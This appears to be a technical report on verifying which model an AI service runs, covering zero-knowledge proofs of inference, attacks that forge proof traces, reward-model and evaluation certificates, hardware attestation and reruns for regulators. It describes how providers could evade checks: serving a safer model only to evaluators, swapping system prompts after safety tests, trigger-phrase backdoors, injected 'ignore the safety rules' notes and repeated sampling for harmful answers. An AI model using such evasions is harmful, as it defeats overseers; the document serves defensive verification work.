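The language-model test compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. Over 25 short texts, the average difference grew from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. The test is demanding because a dishonest provider would usually substitute a smaller model that differs more. It is also small, and the reported path comparisons cover only the last token of each text.

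The experiments measure a difference by applying the true model's weights to the previous layer's values from both models and comparing the results. A verifier can't do this, because it never sees the true model's values. Instead, it compares a recomputed value with the one in the provider's own trace. In the small network above, the forged 6 is far from the true 4, but half the paths still pass. The experiments are therefore good evidence that different models produce different traces, but weaker evidence of how often the path test would catch a different model.

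The same reservation applies to the attacks. In one, an attacker used gradient descent, the usual training method, to search for internal values that would reproduce the true model's output. Across about 3.5 million paths on Llama-2-7B, the closest attempt differed from the true values by 0.373. In another, the attacker swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the values inside the network to fit. The smallest difference was then much lower, at 0.031.

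A third attack worked backwards from the output of a tiny three-layer network by inverting its matrices. It never matched all the layers to within 0.0001, but it matched them to within 0.1 in 73% of cases. The attack's success therefore depends on how much rounding error the verifier tolerates, and a service with noisy floating-point arithmetic may not be able to set that tolerance very low. The researchers say that stronger attacks may exist.

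The method's appeal is its speed. Committing to a Llama-2-7B trace takes milliseconds, and checking one path takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. But its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

This advantage soon disappears if the provider forges single values, because the auditor has to repeat the test many times. In a layer 4,096 values wide, as in Llama-2-7B, one path finds a single forged value with a probability of at most 1/4,096. Reaching the 88% chance of detection in the earlier example would take about 8,600 paths. At 3.4 MB each, those proofs would total 29 GB, about twice the size of the model at 16 bits per weight. Every opening contains actual weights, so the auditor would also have collected a large part of the model. The researchers suggest proving each path in zero knowledge, which would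 keep the weights secret and probably still take far less time than proving the whole network, but they haven't built this.

The paper also describes a way to get full assurance from a very small check if two servers run the model and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, a referee compares their committed traces at the halfway point. If the traces agree up to there, the first disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this about 30 times finds the first disagreement among a billion values, and the referee then recomputes only that value. For a closed model, the second server would need the weights, so either the owner would have to trust another company with them or the customer would have to trust two servers run by the same company.

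### A small component

Many AI services use small models around the main one. A safety classifier may screen prompts and replies, and a reward model scores how good a reply is, usually to guide training. A provider can prove the small model in full and leave the large one alone. If *V* is the small model's weights, *C<sub>V</sub>* the commitment to them, *g* its architecture, *u* the text it reads and *s* its verdict, the statement is

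$$\exists\, V:\quad \mathrm{Open}(C_V,V)=1\quad\text{and}\quad g(V,u)=s .$$

The main model's weights *W* don't appear in it. This helps the prover, because the main model can be any size, stay in floating point and sample its tokens at random.

Developers can also choose which sections of a single model to prove. *DSperse* (2025), a framework by Ivanov, Freiberg and Isah, cuts a model into slices and proves the ones the developer considers most important. It relies on audits, repeated computation or financial incentives to keep those slices consistent with the rest, so the assurance for the whole model is no stronger than these measures.

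Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) worked out in *VRMaaS* what a proof for a reward model must contain if other organisations will act on the score. Their example is a marketplace where workers submit model responses, one company scores them and another pays according to the score. The scoring company could attach an old high score to a new response, so a correct proof of inference isn't enough. In a test on two small models, an ordinary inference proof remained valid after the researchers replaced the information accompanying it in six ways. Their own system rejected every substitution they tried, because its verifier also checks the request's identifier, the commitment to the weights, the numerical settings and the version of the verifier.

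They proved reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Generating a proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking it took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. The integer versions disagreed with the originals about which of two responses was better in 1 to 6.5% of cases. Proofs for small models can still be slow. The slowest of these took about 22 times the 9.3 seconds that FlashProve averages for a 1,024-token request on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, although FlashProve reaches that speed through batching.

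Liao and colleagues also leave out of the proof the steps that cut the text into tokens and turn them into numbers. The request's identifier contains hashes of the prompt and the response, but the proof doesn't show that the numbers entering the model came from that text. A provider could run the model on a better response, obtain a high score, and attach the identifier of the worse one. The requester can close this gap by preparing the numbers itself, if the proof also commits the provider to using them. The optional check on a blockchain confirms only selected parts of the calculation, so a payment system that needs the full guarantee has to wait for an auditor to verify the complete proof.

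Even a perfect proof for a component doesn't connect it to the main model's traffic. Suppose a provider proves that its safety classifier rated a text harmless. The text might be an innocuous paragraph that no customer ever received. The provider might also have ignored the verdict, or run the classifier on only half its replies. A complete link needs several more conditions:

- The text *u* in the statement has to be the prompt and reply the customer actually exchanged. The customer can check this by comparing the two.
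- The service has to act on the verdict. The provider can publish a rule, such as blocking every reply that scores above 0.9, and anyone who receives a reply with a higher proven score has evidence that it broke the rule.
- Every reply has to go through the classifier. Customers can enforce this by rejecting replies that arrive without a proof.

An outside auditor who never sees the conversations is in a weaker position. The provider could publish a commitment to a log of all its replies and prove the classifier's verdict on a random sample, but it could leave replies out of the log. To detect omissions, some customers would have to keep signed receipts and check that their own conversations are included. None of this would show which main model produced the replies. That may not matter to a customer who only wants harmful text filtered out.

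### A fixed evaluation run

The remaining kind of partial proof covers a test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*. The developer of a private model proves its outputs on a public dataset and packages the proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed weights achieved a stated accuracy or fairness score. With test questions *x<sub>i</sub>*, reference answers *a<sub>i</sub>* and a marking rule σ, the statement is

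$$\exists\, W:\quad \mathrm{Open}(C,W)=1\quad\text{and}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(f(W,x_i),a_i\big)=m .$$

The sum has to include every question in a test set fixed beforehand. If the developer could drop questions afterwards, a model that answered 600 of 1,000 correctly could be certified at 100% on the 600.

Evaluations suit today's proof systems better than live traffic does. The developer pays for the proof once per model, and no user is waiting for a reply. At FlashProve's reported speed, proving the answers to 10,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 26 hours and cost less than $80 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A multiple-choice test needs only one output token per question, so a one-token proof covers the model's whole answer. The developer can also run the test on the integer model from the start, which avoids any mismatch with stored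 floating-point replies.

The certificate covers the weights behind the commitment *C*, and it benefits customers only if the same weights answer their requests. If a proof for a reply refers to the same commitment as the certificate, the model that passed the test also wrote that reply. If the provider proves nothing about its traffic, the certificate shows only that it has a model that scores *m*, and customers' replies may come from a different one. Proofs for a random sample of requests would detect such a substitution at the rates worked out above. A provider that serves the floating-point original instead of the certified integer version would fail many of these checks, even though it has not swapped the model in the ordinary sense.

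The inputs have to match as well. Suppose a developer uses the system prompt to tell the model to refuse medical questions during a safety test, and then to answer them when serving customers. The proofs for the test and the service can all refer to the same commitment to the weights and be valid, because the weights never changed. The certificate applies to the service only if both use the same system prompt. The developer can make this checkable by committing to the system prompt and including that commitment in both of the statements being proved.

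## What a valid proof tells an evaluator or a regulator

Suppose a public institute tests a new closed-weight model, Model A, before its release. It finds that the model refuses nearly all requests for help making a dangerous pathogen, and it publishes a favourable report. Six months later, the institute wants evidence that the company is still serving Model A to the public. Assume for now that the company can prove every token of every reply, without FlashProve's limits on length, arithmetic and sampling. The institute still has to establish that the proofs are about the model it tested and the conversations customers actually have.

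### Connecting the commitment to the tested model

Every proof refers to a weight commitment, so the institute has to know that the commitment is to the weights it tested. If it ran its tests remotely on the company's servers, it never saw those weights. The company could have answered the test questions with a cautious model and then published a commitment to a different one.

The company can rule this out by proving its test answers against the commitment. Alternatively, an institute employee working inside the company could watch the software compute the commitment from the file that the test servers load. The evidence then depends on that person being honest and competent.

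Someone also has to publish the commitment under the name "Model A". Ticong notes that this has to be a party that customers trust, not the service under examination. The institute is well placed to do this. Its certificate could list the commitment, the test date, the number format of the weights and the instructions the model received.

A large service could use up a FlashProve commitment within days, so the certificate would soon need updating, and the institute can't repeat its tests that often. In principle, the company could instead prove that the old and new commitments contain the same weights. The institute would pick a random point, and the company would prove in zero knowledge that both weight polynomials have the same value there. Repeating a few hundred of the old test questions would be much weaker evidence, because a company can train a model to behave differently only when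 a prompt contains a particular phrase.

The company may also have changed the model. Any change to the weights requires a new commitment, whether it improves the model's Portuguese or removes its refusals. Comparing commitments shows the institute that the weights changed, but not whether the change matters. The institute therefore needs a rule for updates, such as requiring the company to explain each one and repeating a short set of safety tests.

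### Connecting the proof to a customer's conversation

The customer's question is only part of the model's input. The company may add a system prompt, notes from earlier conversations and documents from a search. The institute's results apply only if the service uses the same instructions as the tests.

A commitment to the system prompt is enough to check this if the prompt never changes. But many system prompts contain the date or facts about the customer, such as their location. The institute would then have to approve a template, and the proof would have to show that each prompt fits it. A program can easily check that a date field contains a date, but it is much harder to check that a customer notes field doesn't contain an instruction to ignore the safety rules.

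The customer then has to compare the text on the screen with the tokens in the proof. Software can do this if the service delivers the model's text unchanged. If the service removes hidden reasoning or reformats the answer, the proof or the checking software has to account for that step.

The institute usually isn't part of these conversations. It could open ordinary accounts and send its own requests, but the company might recognise the accounts from their payment details, network addresses or unusually frequent questions about pathogens. The company could then give the institute Model A and everyone else a cheaper model. Proofs help because any customer can check one. Volunteers could verify their own replies and report only the failures, so the institute wouldn't have to read their conversations.

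When a customer sends a request, the company shouldn't know whether the customer will check the reply. If it sends proofs only to customers who sign up for them, it can give those customers the approved model and everyone else a different one. Customers should therefore be able to request a proof after receiving the reply, and the company should have to commit to each exchange before it learns which ones it must prove.

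A random sample also requires a complete list of requests. Some customers may use the company's own app, while others reach the model through a cloud platform or a private contract. If the list covers only the app, even a perfect sample provides no evidence about the other channels. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers, which could give the institute an independent count. Ansari adds that this is harder for inference than for training, because inference involves huge numbers of small requests, often generated by programs, and monitoring them affects users' privacy.

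| What the institute needs to know | What cryptography can supply | What people or institutions must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment contains the tested weights | Proofs of the test answers | A trusted publisher of the commitment under the model's name |
| A replacement commitment contains the same weights | A proof that the two sets of weights are equal | A rule for deciding when an updated model needs new tests |
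| The model received approved instructions | A commitment to the system prompt | Review of the instructions and of the parts that vary |
| Customers received the proved replies | A proof covering every token and the stopping rule | Customers or software that compare the text and report failures |
| The sample represents all traffic | Signed receipts, a committed log and random selection | An independent count of requests across all channels |

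### What remains open after a complete proof

If all these connections hold, the institute knows that Model A wrote the replies under the approved instructions, but not that the replies are safe or accurate. If its tests missed a way of getting dangerous advice out of the model, every correctly proved copy has the same weakness.

The way people use a model can also change the risk without changing a single weight. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden question has an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. A user who tries 300 times has a probability of

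$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

of succeeding at least once. Every reply, including the harmful one, can have a valid proof. An evaluation that asked each question once would have given a poor estimate of this risk. Ansari lists repeated sampling among the ways that capability can increase after training, along with longer reasoning and the software that turns a model into an agent.

Tools raise a similar problem. If Model A writes a command to search a medical database, a proof can show that it wrote the command, but not that the search took place or that the results came from the database. The results return to the model as input, which the proof doesn't verify, so the company could insert a false result and still prove that Model A correctly processed the text it received. The company could also give Model A tools it didn't have during the tests, such as laboratory equipment or code execution.

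A proof for the main model doesn't cover a separate safety filter either, even if the institute's favourable result depended on one.

Any number of proofs about Model A can't show that a company isn't running Model B, because each proof is evidence only that one computation took place. To conclude that no other model is in use, an evaluator or regulator needs to know about all the company's computing activity, including work that never reaches a customer.

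### The uses Anthropic proposes

Infobae reports that Anthropic suggests using FlashProve to help independent evaluators, detect compromised servers, document security reviews and enforce rules about approved models. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) also mentions using it to confirm that hardware is serving inference, which could support agreements to pace AI development. Some of these uses need far more outside evidence than others.

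Detecting a compromised server is probably the easiest use of a proof. The company already trusts its own commitment and knows which prompts it uses. It can send test requests and look for replies without valid proofs, as long as an attacker can't distinguish the tests from customer traffic. But the company doesn't need to hide the weights from itself, so it could instead rerun a sample of requests on an isolated machine, using a small fraction of the computation that proving requires. A proof is more useful when the company wants to keep the weights off the checking machine, for example because an employee might steal them.

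A software developer could also prove that a particular security model reviewed its code. An insurer would see the code, the prompt and the report, and know that the report came from the committed model. The insurer would still have to read the prompt, because the developer could tell the model to ignore a known weakness. The developer could also reword the request until the report was favourable. Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same input, but renaming a variable may change the answer. The insurer should therefore choose the prompt itself and require the developer to register the code before the review.

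To enforce rules about approved models, a regulator could publish a list of commitments to those models. An inspector who found a reply without a valid proof for a listed model would have a reason to investigate. This would work well for a reseller that had promised to serve an approved open-weight model. It would work less well for a company that ran an unapproved model for its own staff, because the staff would have no reason to report it.

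A regulator would probably also need new legal powers. Ansari compares the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations with similar US rules, since revoked, and the UK's emerging approach. These compute thresholds all apply to training and impose no obligation on inference, so a company that supplied a proof of inference would be giving evidence that the thresholds don't currently require.

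### Agreements to pace AI development

Anthropic describes proofs of inference more cautiously in this context, saying they "could contribute to a toolkit" for checking compliance with pacing requirements. Suppose an agreement limits how much computing capacity a company may use for training. The company has 10,000 H100s and says that all of them are answering customers' requests. Inspectors want to know whether some are training a new model.

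At the speed of the ordinary serving software in FlashProve's benchmark, the company's GPUs could process about 79 million prompt tokens a second. If its verified logs account for only 50 million a second, about 37% of the capacity may be available for something else. The company might instead have slow software, and a proof can't rule that out because it doesn't record how long the original inference took or how many GPUs it used. Real workloads would also make the calculation harder, since generating a token takes more GPU time than processing a prompt token.

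Even a perfect count of inference wouldn't show how much of it served users and how much was used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, another program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating the answers is inference, so the developer can give a valid proof of it while using the results to train a more capable model. Inspectors would need to know where the prompts came from and what happened to the answers.

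They would also need to know that the company has no other GPUs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a system that depends on guarding and inspecting the facilities. Inspectors would check that the monitoring equipment was wired correctly, but wouldn't need to examine the chips' internal structure. Confidential data would stay inside the facility, and inspectors would receive only information that both sides had agreed to disclose. Proofs of inference could explain part of the activity at such a site, but they could not reveal a second site.

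The rules that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 raise further problems of this kind. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), they would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait.

To check that the company is observing the wait, an inspector has to know that nobody used the new model for this research. Proofs that researchers used an older model on Monday don't rule out that they used the new one on Tuesday. Proofs could establish compliance only if inspectors had a complete record of the research computers' work and the company could account for all of it.

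Amodei also proposes giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees and requiring tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. These measures would supply much of what the proofs lack. A licensed tester could publish the commitment for the model it examined, while evaluators inside the company could inspect job records and ask staff about work that doesn't appear in them. The evaluators could also check inference without a zero-knowledge proof.

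### Signed reports from chips

Hardware attestation is the main alternative to a zero-knowledge proof for a closed model. In a typical design, the chip contains a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. When the server starts, the chip hashes the serving program and signs the hash. The program hashes the weights as it loads them, includes the result in the attestation report, and creates another key to sign its replies. A customer can trace these signatures from a reply back to the manufacturer.

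For Model A, the institute could inspect the serving program and publish the hashes of the program and the weights. The program can use floating-point arithmetic and random sampling, and handle long conversations, without a separate proof of every operation. It can also include the safety filter and the rule for acting on the filter's result, so a single signed report would cover parts of the service that a proof for the main model leaves out. If the program calls an outside search tool, that tool needs its own evidence.

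The institute has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's security. This is awkward because the company under examination has physical control of the machine. If the company extracts one signing key, it can produce false reports that look genuine until somebody discovers the theft and revokes the key. An error in the serving program is also dangerous, because the chip's report will correctly identify the program without revealing the flaw.

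*AViD Workshop 2026* says that modern processors and some AI accelerators already support remote attestation. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites Google's Private AI Compute as a production service that uses it. Anthropic has also worked on the approach, and its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the tools as a way to protect both model weights and users' data. *Maverick* describes these systems' performance as practical but warns that their security guarantees may not always hold.

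### Running the model again

An evaluator with access to the weights can rerun some of the company's requests and compare internal values, as TOPLOC and VeriLLM do. Each rerun takes about as much computation as processing the text as a prompt. A TOPLOC fingerprint for a 500-token reply takes only about 4 kB of storage, compared with nearly 19 MB for a FlashProve proof.

MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a method called Token-DiFR that uses only the reply's tokens. It compares them with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. Many different tokens could otherwise be plausible at each position, but the shared seed leaves the provider little freedom to depart from the correct sequence. The method detects sampling errors, simulated bugs and compressed versions of a model, and adds no overhead for the provider.

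Ordinary customers of a closed model can't use these methods, but the institute can if its staff work inside the company. The company could keep the weights and customer conversations in a secure room, where the evaluator could choose requests at random and supervise the reruns. The evaluator would also have to verify that the trusted copy contained the weights from the original test. The public would have to trust the institute's report, since nobody outside the room could repeat the check.

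### Hidden prompts and outsourced multiplication

A server that can't read a request can't easily distinguish a test question with a known answer from a customer's real question, so private inference can make checking easier as well as protect the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* builds checks on top of systems that use homomorphic encryption or split the computation among several parties. Its checks are much faster than a leading zero-knowledge method on a 7-billion-parameter model, but both kinds of private inference add a lot of overhead. When several parties share the computation, much of that overhead is communication between them.

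This may suit a hospital that already needs to hide its prompts. It suits the institute in the example less well, because the institute wants evidence about the public service. If the public service doesn't use private inference, checking a separate private version won't show what other customers receive. The institute would also have to assess the provider's privacy method first, because the possible attacks depend on it.

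For open-weight models, a customer can check the arithmetic almost directly. In the *Maverick* protocol, the server does the large matrix multiplications, and the customer's computer checks the products and does the remaining steps, such as attention and activation functions.

To check that *y* = *Mx* without repeating the multiplication, the protocol first applies an error-correcting code. Write *E* for the encoding matrix and prepare *Q* = *EM* in advance. For a random row *k*, the customer checks that

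$$(Qx)_k=(Ey)_k .$$

The left side needs only one row of *Q*, so it takes far less work than multiplying by all of *M*. Suppose the correct result is (3, 5), but the server sends (3, 6). Checking one of the two entries at random would miss the error half the time. After the Reed–Solomon encoding used earlier for the same pairs, three of the four entries differ, so one random check misses the error only a quarter of the time. Ten independent checks would miss it about once in a million times.

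In the paper's tests, a laptop used this method to generate 7 to 15 tokens a second from a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model that it couldn't run by itself. A desktop with a consumer GPU generated 24 to 33 tokens a second. The server did almost no extra work, and converting the matrix multiplications to integers increased the model's perplexity by 0.2%.

The paper contrasts these speeds with the 58.8 seconds that FlashProve takes to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. The comparison is fair for a customer who needs one proof immediately, but it overstates the difference for an audit, because batching cuts FlashProve's time per request to about a sixth. *Maverick* also relies on public weights, so it can't verify Model A unless the company reveals the weights, which FlashProve keeps secret.

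In the mode that reaches these speeds, the server can read the customer's prompt. A separate mode hides the prompt, but the customer and server must exchange messages for every matrix multiplication, so it needs a very fast connection. *Maverick* also cites a concurrent system by Gupta, Katz and Miers that offers both privacy and verification.

| Method | What the checker must trust | Who learns what | Additional computation |
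|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof, as in FlashProve | The cryptography and the verifier software | The checker learns the architecture, and the provider reads the prompt | 70 to 95 times prompt processing |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the chip's physical security and the approved program | The checker can verify hashes without seeing the weights | Low enough for commercial use |
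| Re-running | The person or organisation doing the rerun | The checker needs the weights and the conversation | About one parallel pass per checked request |
| Checks built on private inference | The privacy method and, in some systems, that the servers don't collude | The server doesn't learn the prompt | High, mainly for the private inference |
| *Maverick* | The cryptography and the customer's software | Everyone can see the weights, and the server reads the prompt in the fast mode | Almost none for the server, with some work for the customer |

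### Attestation now or proofs later

The best argument for using attestation now is that the institute needs evidence about a service that is already running, and FlashProve can't yet provide it. Without attestation, the institute has little besides the company's word. An attested server can process customers' long conversations, using the same arithmetic and sampling as the public service, and its report can cover the filter as well as the model. The company could still cheat by breaking the chip's protections, but that is harder than quietly changing a routing rule.

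The institute can strengthen this evidence by rerunning a random sample of requests inside the company. A company that extracted a chip's key could forge the signed reports, but the reruns could still reveal replies from the wrong model. Occasional zero-knowledge proofs would add a check that doesn't depend on the chip maker or on the staff supervising the reruns. For now, these proofs work only if the company serves the integer model and keeps its requests short.

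The case for waiting is stronger when the parties don't trust the same chip maker. In an agreement between two countries, each might suspect the other could pressure a manufacturer or get around the protections on machines it controls. Ansari concludes that none of the twenty mechanisms in the survey is adequate against a state-level deployer with advanced capabilities. A sound proof would at least remove the need to trust the chip that made it. Inspectors could also check it years later without asking the manufacturer whether somebody had stolen a key.

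Proofs may improve quickly enough to be worth waiting for in such an agreement, since FlashProve is much faster than VerInf's reported speed. But faster proofs wouldn't reveal undeclared computers or show what a company did with its replies. The countries would still need inspections, so they could start building that part of the system before the proofs were ready.

Waiting for suitable proofs would leave Model A's customers with no independent evidence. Attestation combined with supervised reruns looks like the better choice today, as long as the institute has access to the company's premises. When it first tests the model, the institute should also record a hash of the weights together with a secret random number. If such proofs become available, the company can reopen that record under the institute's supervision and create a new commitment from the same file.
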